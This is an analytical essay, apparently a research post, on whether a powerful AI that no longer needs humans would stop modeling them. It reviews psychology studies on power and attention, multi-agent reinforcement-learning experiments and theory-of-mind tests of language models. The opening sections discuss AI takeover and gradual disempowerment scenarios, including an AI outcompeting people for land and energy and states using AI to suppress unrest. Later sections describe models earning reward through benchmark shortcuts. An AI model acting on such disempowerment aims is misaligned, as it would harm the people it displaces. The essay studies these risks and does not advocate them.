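Trade also takes very little shared understanding. People would gladly leave honey in the garden for the ants in their house if they could tell the ants to move out in exchange. An AI that wanted a valley for solar panels could make its residents a similar offer while knowing almost nothing about them beyond what they would accept. Grace grants that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, but sees no reason for this to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful. People might therefore still have niche uses for a while after AI becomes very powerful.

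Bees are a more encouraging precedent. Humans could probably wipe them out, but crops need pollinators, so people have a selfish reason to protect bees from other threats. A powerful AI might have a similar reason to protect people. It might need to study them to discover that reason, just as people had to understand pollination before they could value bees as pollinators, so an AI that stopped modeling humans early could miss a use for them.

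Being useful doesn't guarantee that a creature will be treated well, though, or that its user will take much interest in what it wants. Beekeepers breed bees, truck the hives around, calm the bees with smoke and replace their honey with syrup. A good beekeeper knows when bees fly and what makes them swarm, but can do the job without considering what a bee would prefer. An AI that kept people for some narrow purpose might likewise model only the behavior relevant to that purpose.

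Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that being useful would protect people for long, even as much as it protects bees. They argue in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that something can be useful without being the best way to do anything. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. And if a superintelligence wanted a variety of advice, it could design AI minds that are far more diverse than people and take fewer resources to run.

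*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that even if people were the best means to an AI's goals, the people now alive, living freely, would not be. Hens are the best way humans have to get eggs, so humans keep them in factory farms and breed them to lay faster. People who press for better conditions do so because they care about chickens. A better way to make the product would remove the reason to keep the animal at all, as synthetic meat might do for cows.

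Yudkowsky and Soares make the same reply to the hope that an AI that loved truth would keep people around as a source of it. An AI might study humans to learn how intelligence evolves, what aliens might be like or how its own makers thought. This would take more modeling than any other use of humans, because understanding them is the goal. But the AI might not need living people once it had enough records. Each further year of study would presumably teach it less, so it might keep an excellent model of the people it had studied and lose interest in later generations.

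Their argument is convincing about what an AI with unlimited options would build from scratch, but weaker about the years before that. People already exist, feed themselves and heal when injured, and using a worse tool that is already in place often takes fewer resources than building a better one. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a small number of horses stayed useful after cars replaced most of them. (Others survived because their owners loved them, not because they were useful.) So the bee example gives some reason to expect that humans would stay useful for longer, but not permanently.

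### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also become less important through many separate decisions, without any AI planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, applies his argument to economies and cultures as well as states. People steer all three deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the paper suggests that being needed may protect them even more. As AI takes over their work, both protections weaken, even if each AI does what its owner asks. Resisting this is hard because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

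The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which relies more on income from a source such as oil than on its citizens' taxes. Such states have less need to listen to their citizens, though they still share out wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits might also have less need to listen, and if it had automated soldiers, it might not need the army's loyalty either. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

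The effect on modeling would differ from one part of society to another. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy, so companies have good reason to predict what households want. If wages largely disappeared and most buyers were AI systems, companies would have less reason to do so, much as the six-step argument suggests. In policing and persuasion, AI could model people more closely. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI might let states predict unrest and shut it down early, and might find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently than earlier technology did. People would then lose influence partly because AI predicted them so well.

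A state that relies on heading off protests has to keep predicting them, however weak the protesters are. This is a problem for the idea that a powerful actor stops modeling people as they lose power. The state could stop only once protests no longer threatened anything, so we would still need to know when people stop mattering as opponents.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, observes that they also assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled when machines could do 99 percent of most jobs, AI would still need people for the rest, and those people could still go on strike.

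## Do people who gain power stop modeling others?

Psychologists have spent about forty years testing whether power makes people pay less attention to others. The best-known theory is Fiske's. In *Controlling other people*, Fiske argues that people watch whoever controls their outcomes, because they want to predict that person and gain some influence over what happens to them. An employee who wants a raise learns what puts the boss in a good mood. Fiske gives three explanations for why the boss studies the employee less:

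- The powerful *need not* pay attention, because they can control their own outcomes without it.
- They *cannot*, because other demands overload their attention.
- They *may not want to*, if they have a strong need for dominance.

Only the lack of need corresponds to steps 3 to 5 of the argument about AI. *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (Overbeck and Park, 2001) explains that a boss usually has many employees to keep track of, while each employee has one boss. This overload would affect even a boss who depended on every employee. The need for dominance may not be an effect of power. If domineering people are more likely both to seek power and to ignore their subordinates, powerful people would tend to be inattentive even if gaining power changed no one.

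Under Fiske's theory, inattentive bosses also fall back on stereotypes, predicting people from the groups they belong to. A stereotype is still a model of a person, though a coarse and often wrong one. The grid AI would be doing the same if it treated every lineworker as the average lineworker, and so sent someone with a bad shoulder up a pylon.

### Dependence and control

Erber and Fiske (1984), in *Outcome dependency and attention to inconsistent information*, tested the part of the theory that concerns dependence. They suspected that people sometimes ignore information that contradicts their expectations of someone, but pay more attention to it when their own outcomes depend on that person. In two studies, dependence did increase participants' attention to contradictory information, but not to information that fit their expectations. Participants in the second study also thought aloud,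 and the dependent ones made more comments about what the other person was like while taking in the contradictory information.

Decision theory would predict much the same pattern, because information that confirms an agent's expectations rarely changes its choice. The pattern also suggests how an agent's model of humans might start to fail if the agent stopped depending on them. The model would still work for people who behave as expected, while the agent overlooked the exceptions. But Erber and Fiske measured differences in how much attention people paid, so their result doesn't show that people who don't depend on others stop modeling them.

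Control over other people can draw attention to information that fits stereotypes about them. Goodwin, Fiske and colleagues examined this in *Power Can Bias Impression Processes*. In one experiment, as Overbeck and Park describe it, some participants had a 30 percent say in which high school students would get internships, and others had no say. They all read the applicants' files, two of which contained information that fit stereotypes of Hispanic people. Those with a say spent relatively more time on that information. Neither group depended on the applicants, so a lack of dependence can't explain the difference.

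Goodwin and colleagues conclude from the whole series, including the study that varied control and dependence separately, that powerful people stereotype in two ways. They do it "by default" when they overlook information that contradicts a stereotype, and "by design" when they look for information that confirms it. Another of their experiments measured how people used information about others. Participants learned the college majors and personality traits of four people who would either have power over them or be under their power. Participants without power based their liking for the four almost entirely on the traits, while powerful participants relied on the traits and the majors about equally.

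If AI worked the same way, the grid AI would be less likely to notice when a human crew did something it hadn't expected once robots arrived. Having more authority over the crews would bias what it looked for, even while it still needed them.

### Remembering what power felt like

Many later experiments asked participants to remember having power instead of giving them any. The most famous are in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, which Adam Galinsky and colleagues published in 2006. Participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone or, in the comparison group, a time when someone had power over them. In one experiment they then drew a capital E on their own forehead. People who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backward to everyone else.

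In another of the experiments, participants imagined having a bad meal with a colleague at an expensive restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then e-mailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." Participants knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way to know. Participants rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. Those who had recalled having power gave an average rating of 3.74, against 4.84 for those who had recalled being under someone's power. The powerful group apparently did worse at setting aside what only they knew.

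That experiment had 42 participants. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues repeated it in *Many Labs 3* (2016) with 2,969 participants, online and at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. Two of the original authors, Galinsky and Ena Inesi, gave suggestions on the design. The difference between the groups almost vanished, falling from 0.77 standard deviations in the original to 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. Even the top of that interval is only about an eighth of the original estimate.

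In the replication, participants who had recalled having power gave an average rating of 3.75, and the others gave 3.80. Both averages are close to that of the original *high-power* group. Comparing samples from different places and years is risky, but it looks as if most people do badly at this task whether or not they feel powerful, and the low-power group in the 2006 experiment happened to do unusually well.

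Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, arguing that the effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a time when they had power might end up feeling powerless. Ebersole and colleagues found that the result didn't depend on how much participants wrote, but length is a poor measure of ease. Their participants also did several unrelated experiments in the same session, in random order, which could have weakened any feeling of power. These objections are reasonable, but if they are right, the effect is too delicate to tell us much about presidents or executives.

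The evidence from the letter E is weak too. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated that experiment in person and ran versions of it online with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 would mean power made no difference. This result is compatible with no effect and with a modest effect in either direction.

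*Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) used a similar approach to study *motor resonance*, the activation of similar brain networks when people perform an action and when they watch someone else perform it. The researchers put participants in a high-power, neutral or low-power frame of mind, then used magnetic stimulation to measure the output of their motor cortex while they watched another person act. The high-power group showed less resonance than the low-power group. The Varsity's *being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reports that scientists recommended repeating the experiment with more participants. A later study, *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, found that online status was associated with differences in motor output. According to the paper, these differences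 can't be attributed to motor resonance in particular, because the study didn't record from a control muscle. Even if the original result is right, responding less to someone's movements is very different from having a worse idea of what they believe.

All these experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about AI, which is that writing about an old job as a camp counselor doesn't change what people control today or whom they depend on. So the failed replications remove some of the most quoted evidence that power makes people self-centered, but they do little to support or weaken Fiske's claim about dependence.

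### Bosses who remembered more

The strongest evidence against Fiske's theory comes from experiments in which participants had power over somebody, or thought they did. Overbeck and Park randomly assigned students to play either a professor or a student in an e-mail exchange. Participants believed they were writing to four other people, but the researchers had scripted all the messages. Students made requests, such as an extension on a paper, and professors granted or refused them. The professors' outcomes did not depend on the students.

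Each of the four scripted characters had a personality and sent three messages, each containing one fact that mattered for the request and one that didn't. For example, an irresponsible character had left an assignment until the last minute and once played on the amateur golf circuit. Afterward, participants wrote down everything they remembered, then tried to match each fact to the right person. A second study replaced professors and students with judges and attorneys, since undergraduates might have found playing a professor more novel than playing a student. A third study gave both groups memos about running the court, and the judges had to make decisions about them.

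| Study | Relevant facts recalled, powerful | Relevant facts recalled, powerless | Relevant facts matched to the right person, powerful | Relevant facts matched to the right person, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Professors and students | 5.8 of 12 | 1.6 of 12 | 8.5 of 12 | 4.7 of 12 |
| 2. Judges and attorneys | 5.3 of 12 | 2.6 of 12 | 8.3 of 12 | 6.3 of 12 |
| 3. Judges and attorneys, with memos | 4.7 of 6 | 3.6 of 6 | 5.1 of 6 | 5.1 of 6 |

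In the first study, guessing would have given about 3 correct matches out of 12, so the students did only a little better than chance at telling their professors apart. The professors also recognized the four personalities more accurately.

This is the opposite of what Fiske's theory predicts, but the value of information can explain it. The professors needed the facts in each message to decide whether to grant the request. The students depended completely on the professors, but they learned about a professor only after the decision had been made, so they could use what they learned only to word their next request better. People who depend on others usually have more use for information about them, but here the professors had more use for it, and they remembered more.

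Overbeck and Park tested a related explanation, that the powerless had thought less about the messages. In the second study, attorneys had to summarize each reply from a judge and write down what they would do next. The attorneys remembered more than the students had, but still less than the judges.

So people have reasons to model others besides dependence, but step 3 supports step 5 only if dependence is the sole reason. A grid AI that no longer needed human crews but still approved their leave and assigned their housing would have a use for facts about them, as long as it was trying to make those decisions well. The participants playing professors were presumably trying to do their job well, since people in that role tend to have some idea of what a good professor does. They read the message before answering it without having to be told.

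The third study tested when this advantage disappears. When they also had memos to handle, judges said they devoted 53 percent of their concern to the e-mails, compared with 64 percent for attorneys. Judges still remembered more of the relevant facts, but they were no better than attorneys at knowing who had said what, and worse at telling which characters resembled each other. Overbeck and Park suggest that managers with an organization to run may remember what happened but lose track of which employee was involved.

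I would be more cautious about the matching result than they are.

 

The third study used three characters instead of four and six messages instead of twelve, which made it easier to tell the characters apart. Both groups matched about 85 percent of the relevant facts correctly, so the judges had little room to do better. Scores rose for both, but more for the attorneys, which closed the gap.

In an extra experiment, Overbeck and Park had participants rehearse digits while they handled the e-mails, and the powerful kept their advantage. Being busy was apparently not enough to make them neglect people, but having other duties that seemed important may have been.

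The third study also casts doubt on reading time, a common measure of attention. Judges spent less than half as much time on the e-mails as attorneys did, yet remembered more. Reading times alone would have suggested that the judges were ignoring the attorneys. Goodwin and colleagues relied mostly on reading times, so their results may be weaker evidence of what powerful people know than they seem.

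Overbeck and Park expect the effect of power to vary between workplaces. Bosses in law firms and schools have to know their staff as individuals because the work depends on what particular people can do, while factory managers may treat workers as interchangeable. Overbeck and Park also disagree with how psychologists often use Ann Hopkins's lawsuit against the accounting firm Price Waterhouse to illustrate Fiske's theory. They think Hopkins's superiors knew well what she was like as an individual, and objected that she didn't dress and behave as they thought a woman should.

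### Power and accuracy across many studies

Attention is only useful if it leads to correct beliefs, and here the overall record gives Fiske's theory little support. Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu (2015), in *The vertical dimension of social relations and accurate interpersonal perception*, combined studies of how power, dominance and status relate to accuracy about other people. The answer depended on what kind of power and what kind of accuracy the researchers had measured:

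- People in a higher position, when an experiment put them there, remembered more of what others said.
- People of higher socioeconomic status were better at inferring what others' cues meant on standard tests.
- Dominant personalities were neither better nor worse overall. Those whose dominance was empathic and responsible did better, and those whose dominance was egoistic or aggressive did worse.
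- In live interactions, people whom an experiment put in a higher position made less accurate inferences.

Only the result for live interactions clearly supports the idea that gaining power makes people worse at reading others. It is also the closest to everyday life, but Hall and colleagues say that methodological problems put it in doubt. The result for socioeconomic status doesn't show that power made richer people more accurate, because they also differ from poorer people in education and much else.

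A later review, *Power and Social Information Processing* (Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese), concludes that power in itself makes people neither more nor less accurate about others. It does seem to change how they see them. Powerful people judge others more negatively, with an average correlation of 0.29 in one meta-analysis, and take more interest in whether others can help them reach a goal. They also project their own traits onto others. In one line of research, people prone to dishonesty saw more of it in others when they felt powerful. Using oneself as a model for other people takes little effort, and it works as long as they are similar.

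The largest synthesis in the field is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 1,712 effects from 269,534 participants. It tests a 2003 theory that power makes people pursue rewards and act on impulse, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. The results support the theory, which covers eight outcomes: attention to rewards and to threats, automatic and controlled thinking, positive and negative feelings, and disinhibited and inhibited behavior. These outcomes do not include perspective-taking or accuracy.

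Of the outcomes in the meta-analysis, automatic thinking comes closest to measuring how well people model others, since people who think quickly and with little effort may rely more on stereotypes. But a quick judgment can be right, as when someone who has run repair crews for twenty years sees at a glance that a lineworker is exhausted. The meta-analysis is large enough to give good reason to believe that power changes people's moods and behavior, but it gives almost no reason to believe that power damages their ability to model others.

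### Lost ability or lack of use

When powerful people do neglect others, the neglect seems easy to reverse, which suggests that they can still model them. *Acceleration with steering* reports three experiments that combined power with perspective-taking. In the first two, adding either perspective-taking or accountability to power made decision makers explain their decisions more candidly and respectfully. In the third, pairs of people were assigned roles with different amounts of power and made a decision face to face. Combining power with perspective-taking led them to share critical information and decide more accurately.

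These outcomes mostly concern how people treat and inform each other, so they are indirect evidence about modeling. Still, someone who had lost the ability to see another person's point of view could hardly regain it just because an experimenter asked. According to The Varsity, Michael Inzlicht, who worked on the motor resonance study, similarly believes that everyone has the mental capacity for empathy and that using it depends on motivation.

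Threats can motivate powerful people to pay attention to others. Schmid Mast and colleagues describe research in which people who held power illegitimately were faster to recognize anger in others than people who held it legitimately. Anger may be the first sign that someone is about to challenge them. This fits the earlier point that humans would probably matter to an AI as opponents for longer than they mattered as workers. But this attention can be selective, since a ruler who watches for anger may not notice that people are hungry.

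A sense of responsibility seems to help too. Schmid Mast and colleagues suggest that people who see power as a responsibility toward others read them better than people who see it as an opportunity for themselves. Part of their evidence is a correlation between accuracy and whether someone's dominance is responsible or egoistic, so the direction of cause is unclear. Responsible people might read others well because they care, or they might have become responsible because they could always tell how others felt. However, Overbeck and Park found in a pilot study that emphasizing participants' power more strongly made them feel more responsible for the people under them, so power can apparently create some of the motivation that keeps people attentive.

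It may matter whether power means control over others or independence from them. *Social and Personal Power*, a reply to a replication, maintains that people stereotype to different degrees depending on which kind they recall. It attributes the replication's weaker results to an unreliable measure, so the size of the difference remains uncertain. But an experiment that doesn't separate the two kinds could easily miss an effect of independence, which is the kind of power the argument about AI depends on.

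Laboratory studies of power typically last about an hour, which is too short for people to forget how minds work, so we can't infer from them what decades of power would do. The best evidence would come from people who have held power for years, and some studies find that those higher up in an organization read others *more* accurately. Schmid Mast and colleagues point out that this could be because people who read others well get promoted. To separate that explanation from an effect of power itself, researchers would have to test the same people before they rose and again long afterward.

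"Degrade" could describe four conditions, and the human evidence is mostly about one of them, a capability that people keep but don't use. It offers almost no support for the idea that they lose it.

### Where the human analogy breaks down

Even a solid finding about powerful people might not apply to AI, because several of the proposed causes are peculiar to humans.

Limited attention is the clearest example. A manager with two hundred employees can't read two hundred daily reports, but a grid AI could read all of them, perhaps by running more copies of itself. That would mostly remove the limit behind Fiske's "cannot", but the AI would still have competing priorities. The judges in the third study seem to have shifted their concern to the memos because running the court was part of their job, and an AI could likewise give its computing power to whatever its goals favored. It could be able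 to think about people without having a reason to, a distinction also found in the cost-benefit models of perspective-taking.

Emotion is another difference between people and an AI. The 2025 meta-analysis finds that power changes behavior indirectly, through attention, thinking and emotion, and that emotion accounts for most of the indirect effect. People with power feel better, and this changes how they act. There is no obvious reason why a grid AI would feel better when the robots arrive. There is also no obvious reason why it would have the need for dominance in Fiske's theory, or the need for company that power may reduce in people. An AI trained on human writing might pick up habits that resemble these motives, but experiments on undergraduates can't show whether it would.

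People may also be less likely than an AI to lose the ability to model others altogether. An executive who ignores employees still has to work out what a spouse, children, friends and rivals want, and so practices every day. An AI whose only contact with people was through the repair crews could lose all its practice at once. It could also lose the ability when engineers retrain it for a different job or compress it to save money, and nothing similar happens to an executive. The human evidence could therefore make this risk look smaller than it is.

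No human has the kind of independence that step 4 describes, either. Overbeck and Park note that a chief executive who ignores what others expect of the role may lose the confidence of subordinates or the board, and that even a despot needs people to enforce orders. Every powerful person in these studies depended on other people for food, company and protection. The studies compare people whose dependence on others differs only a little, and an AI that could maintain its own chips, power plants and robots would be far outside that range.

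The part of Fiske's theory that applies best to an AI doesn't depend on human psychology. An agent that can get what it wants without predicting someone has one less reason to predict them. But the reasons powerful people stayed attentive in the experiments may not apply to an AI. Students who played professors and judges brought their own ideas of what a professor or judge owes other people. An AI put in charge of a power grid would have such ideas only if its training had given it some.

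## Do AI systems model others only when it affects their reward?

Researchers can decide exactly what earns an artificial agent a reward and inspect the agent's memory afterward. This lets them test whether the agent models others only when doing so increases its reward, without having to induce a feeling of power in anyone.

### Cooking with fast and slow partners

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* provides the closest test. Two agents share a small kitchen in the video game Overcooked, where they put ingredients in a pot and serve the soup. The agent under study is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory that it updates at every step. It learns by trial and error and is rewarded for delivering soup and, early in training, for useful steps such as putting onions in the pot. It is not designed to model its partner or directly rewarded for doing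 so.

The partners differed in how often they could act on each task. One might wait one step between actions when preparing ingredients and nine when serving. The agent couldn't see these speeds, so it had to infer them from experience. It also had an extra action that set which task its partner worked on, so it was useful to know what each partner was good at.

For comparison, the researchers trained one recurrent agent that always had the same partner and another that had varied partners but couldn't direct them. They then recorded each agent's memory as it worked with 46 partners in 5 kitchen layouts, and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speed at each task from these recordings.

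At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than on random data. Their accuracy rose for all three agents as the agents gained experience with their partners. It was highest for the agent that could direct a varied set of partners, and much lower for the agent that couldn't direct them. That agent's memory held even less about its partners than that of the agent trained with only one partner.

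The agent that couldn't give orders still depended on its partner, since a slow partner meant less soup, but the partner's speed could affect fewer of its choices. This is what the value of information would predict, and it resembles the experiment in which students who played professors remembered more than the students who depended on them. It also suggests that gaining control over people could improve an AI's model of them. A grid AI that assigns crews to jobs has more use for knowing who is good at what than one that has to take whoever turns up.

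An agent seems to model its partner less when it is powerful enough not to need them. In an appendix, the researchers explain why they gave their agent only a moderate speed. A faster agent could still give its partner orders, but it had less to gain from modeling the partner and settled on a way of playing that didn't depend on the partner's traits at all. This is about as close as any experiment comes to the grid AI getting its robots.

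This remark is about the experiment's setup, and it comes without scores or probe results. A proper test would raise the agent's speed in small steps and probe its memory at each one. The whole study took 462 hours of computing on a single type of chip, so this test wouldn't need much computing.

A probe shows that information is present in the agent's memory, which doesn't prove that the agent uses it. An agent that can direct its partner probably also remembers which task it assigned, and a probe could detect that instead of a separate estimate of the partner's speed. Still, the agent tended to assign partners to the task they were faster at, even when their speeds were ones it hadn't seen in training, so it must have had some estimate of speed.

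In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved the new partner to the other task. The agent had encountered such switches in training. Working with the new partner was enough to correct the agent's outdated model.

The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which knew only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding, so they couldn't see their partners. The partners only prepared ingredients and ranged from competent to completely random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for blind agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. These scores are less direct evidence than the probes, but they suggest that an agent has a reason to model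 its partner, even without giving it orders, if the partner's competence affects what the agent itself should do, such as whether to fetch the onions.

These results are about how an agent *learns* a model of others. The agent that couldn't direct its partners never had a good model to lose, so the study doesn't show what happens to a good model once it stops increasing the agent's reward. That depends on what later training does to learned abilities. The study also used only one cooperative game, and knowing two speeds is much simpler than knowing what somebody believes or wants.

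### Earning the reward without the modeling

Agents don't always model others even when their reward depends on it, as Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) found in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). They designed a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. The agents share a reward for correct predictions, which gives them a strong incentive to predict one another well.

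Agents that learned the game together scored almost 10, but agents that received no observations, and so knew nothing about what the others were doing, scored about 9. The agents predicted each other well because they had settled on conventions, which are fixed patterns of action that everyone follows. Even the agents that could see made little use of what they saw or remembered.

The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with programs that each followed their own cycle of actions. Scores fell below 5, and agents that could see did about as badly as agents that couldn't. When new agents were trained alongside such programs from the beginning, the recurrent ones learned to watch their partners and work out where each partner was in its cycle. No fixed convention would have worked, because each program started at a random point. The same kind of network could model others, but did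 so only when there was no easier way to earn the reward.

A powerful AI might also have an easier way to predict people. If the grid AI could get every crew to follow the same script, it could predict them without knowing anything about their thoughts. It would then be badly prepared for the first crew that departed from the script. Unlike in the six-step argument, the AI could end up with a poor model of humans this way while still depending on them completely.

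Competition gives agents a reason to predict each other that conventions can't easily remove, but abundant resources can remove it. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, had two agents compete for food on a grid where each could see only what was nearby. One agent had an extra module that predicted where its opponent was heading. This generally helped, but the advantage faded on a map with densely packed food, where both agents did about as well as they could. On a map with food spread out behind walls, the agent relied less on the module as its own view of the grid improved.

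The module could also go unused because of how training began. When it learned at the same time as the rest of the agent, its early predictions were close to noise, so the part of the agent that chose actions learned to ignore them and rarely started using them later. Petran and Edelkamp solved this by training the module first. This suggests that an agent can ignore information about others for reasons that have little to do with how useful that information is now.

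### What language models learn from text

The agents in these games start with no knowledge of anyone. A language model learns about people much earlier, in *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of mostly human writing. It can predict an angry lineworker's complaint more easily if it has learned what angry people want and how they express it, even though the lineworker can't help or hinder the model.

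So a language model can learn about people without depending on them in the sense that matters for step 3. Training still provides something like a reward, since it favors whatever improves the model's predictions. But people affect that reward because they wrote the training text, whether or not they are useful, powerful or even alive.

Later training adds other pressures, and each gives the model a reason to learn something different about people:

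| Training | What improves the score | What it helps to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Predicting the next word of human writing | What people say and do, including when they behave badly |
| Reward from human judgments | Giving answers that people prefer | What people approve of |
| Reward on tasks | Solving problems with checkable answers, such as math and code | Nothing, unless the task involves people |

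In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested models at many points during pretraining to trace what they learn from text prediction. They used the false-belief task, a standard test of theory of mind. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. A model that keeps track of what David knows should predict that he will look in the garage.

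Models began to perform above chance late in pretraining, and only larger models that had seen a great deal of text did so. Models of similar size trained on about a tenth as much text stayed at chance. Even the best models got the false-belief stories right only when the last sentence was about what David *thinks*, and they did worse than chance when it was about where he went to look.

The word "thinks" seems to account for much of the effect. It pushed models toward the old location even when David had watched Marta move the wine. The largest model also tended to predict that Marta "thinks" the wine is in the garage, although she had moved it herself. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) found the same pattern across 17 models in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, and traced it to pretraining in the one model whose training they could follow. They suggest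 that people mostly write "thinks" when a belief might be wrong, so models learn to expect a mistake. This is real knowledge about how people write, but it can override the facts of the story.

The mechanisms a language model uses to track people's beliefs may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that a group of components in a mid-sized model tracks when a representation differs from the current state of the world. Both beliefs and photographs can be out of date in this way. They leave open whether the model also has components that deal only with beliefs. If most of the mechanisms are general, a language model would have uses for them even if it never dealt with people again, but using them for other things would not keep its knowledge of particular people up to date.

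### What people approve of and what they do

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to give answers that people prefer. People's reactions start to affect the model's reward at this stage, so one might expect this training to make the model better at predicting people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each with one version from before this training and one from after. They used 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller.

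The models without the extra training predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But in games that people played only once, the models with the training won 57 comparisons to 14. They also did better in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but not in later rounds. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training moves models toward predicting what people endorse. That works reasonably well for a first offer. After several rounds, though, people bluff and retaliate, and raters don't reward a model for doing the same.

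A grid AI with this bias might correctly predict that a crew will accept a fair offer from a stranger, but fail to predict that the crew will refuse the same offer after the company has broken three promises.

Shapira and colleagues argue that the models still have the knowledge and that training only changed which behavior they express. They reason that a general loss of ability would have made the adjusted models worse at everything, which didn't happen. This rules out a general loss, but not a selective one, in which a model loses knowledge of grudges while getting better at textbook games. Telling the models to predict what a human would do also didn't close the gap, though it might have if the knowledge were merely unused.

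Training after pretraining seems to help models on the false-belief task. Rivière and colleagues found that it brought the most improvement on the hardest stories, in which David holds a false belief and the last sentence doesn't mention it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions did better overall than models that had only been pretrained. But developers often combine several kinds of training at this stage, so it is hard to tell whether training on human judgments in particular caused the improvement.

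### Does reward on tasks teach theory of mind?

Developers also train AI systems by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has made them much better at math and code. Most of these problems don't involve anyone's beliefs, so there is little reason to expect this training to improve a system's model of humans, except by improving its reasoning in general.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, comparing reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models did better on one theory-of-mind test and worse on another. Neither kind was consistently better on a third, Hi-ToM, which asks questions such as where Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is. More thinking could lower accuracy on Hi-ToM. OpenAI's o3 got 84 percent right at its lowest effort setting and 69 percent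 at its highest.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more positive, proposing that this kind of training makes models' answers more robust without giving them new ways to reason about minds. On that view, a system's model of humans comes mainly from text, and reward on tasks helps the system use it reliably.

Some training tasks are themselves about minds. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers on several theory-of-mind tests. Its accuracy on one of them rose from 20.5 to 91.5 percent. On OpenToM, a test it hadn't trained on, trained versions of the model scored between 57 and 62 percent, while the untrained model scored 59 percent when asked to reason step by step.

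The trained model was also best at the questions that should have been hardest. After training on Hi-ToM questions with up to three layers of belief, it got 73 percent of the one-layer questions right and 94 percent of the four-layer questions, which it had never seen. Before training, it had done much better on one layer than on four. Sarangi and Salam concluded that it had learned patterns in the test instead of theory of mind.

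Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified such a pattern. In Hi-ToM, the answer is nearly always wherever the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. Following this rule gives the right answer to 99 percent of the questions with three or four layers, without any thought about what the other people believe. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight tests they examined, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. (This also makes the Hi-ToM results of Gong and colleagues hard to interpret.)

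They then trained a model of the same size and family on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcuts. Rewarding the model for correct answers and having it reason before answering raised its accuracy from 46 to 89 percent. Without the reasoning, it reached 79 percent, and with ordinary training on examples with correct answers, it reached 83 percent. When they changed a detail that reversed the right answer, for instance by making a character dislike something, the model that had learned to reason lost 8 points, while the one trained on examples lost 17.

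The model's gains also carried over to other tests, though not always by much. Its accuracy rose from 67.5 to 70.4 percent on ToMATO, another test without known shortcuts. It rose from 62 to 71 percent on ExploreToM, but that test has shortcuts, so the larger gain is weaker evidence. I think Zhong and colleagues better explain why the earlier training failed, since the two studies used similar models and got different results from different data. Like the agents that settled on conventions, the model in the earlier study could earn its reward without modeling anyone.

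A system that plays well against an opponent may still have a poor idea of what that opponent believes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. Training a small model on examples of good moves raised its scores against the program it had trained on. Yet in a small test, the model's reports of its opponent's beliefs were less accurate than always guessing 50 percent.

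OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 also had trouble working out its opponent's beliefs. When the researchers told it what the opponent believed, it made the best available choice 96 percent of the time, up from 67 percent. Asking it to work out and report those beliefs itself didn't reliably improve its predictions.

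## Would a trained AI lose a model of humans that it no longer used?

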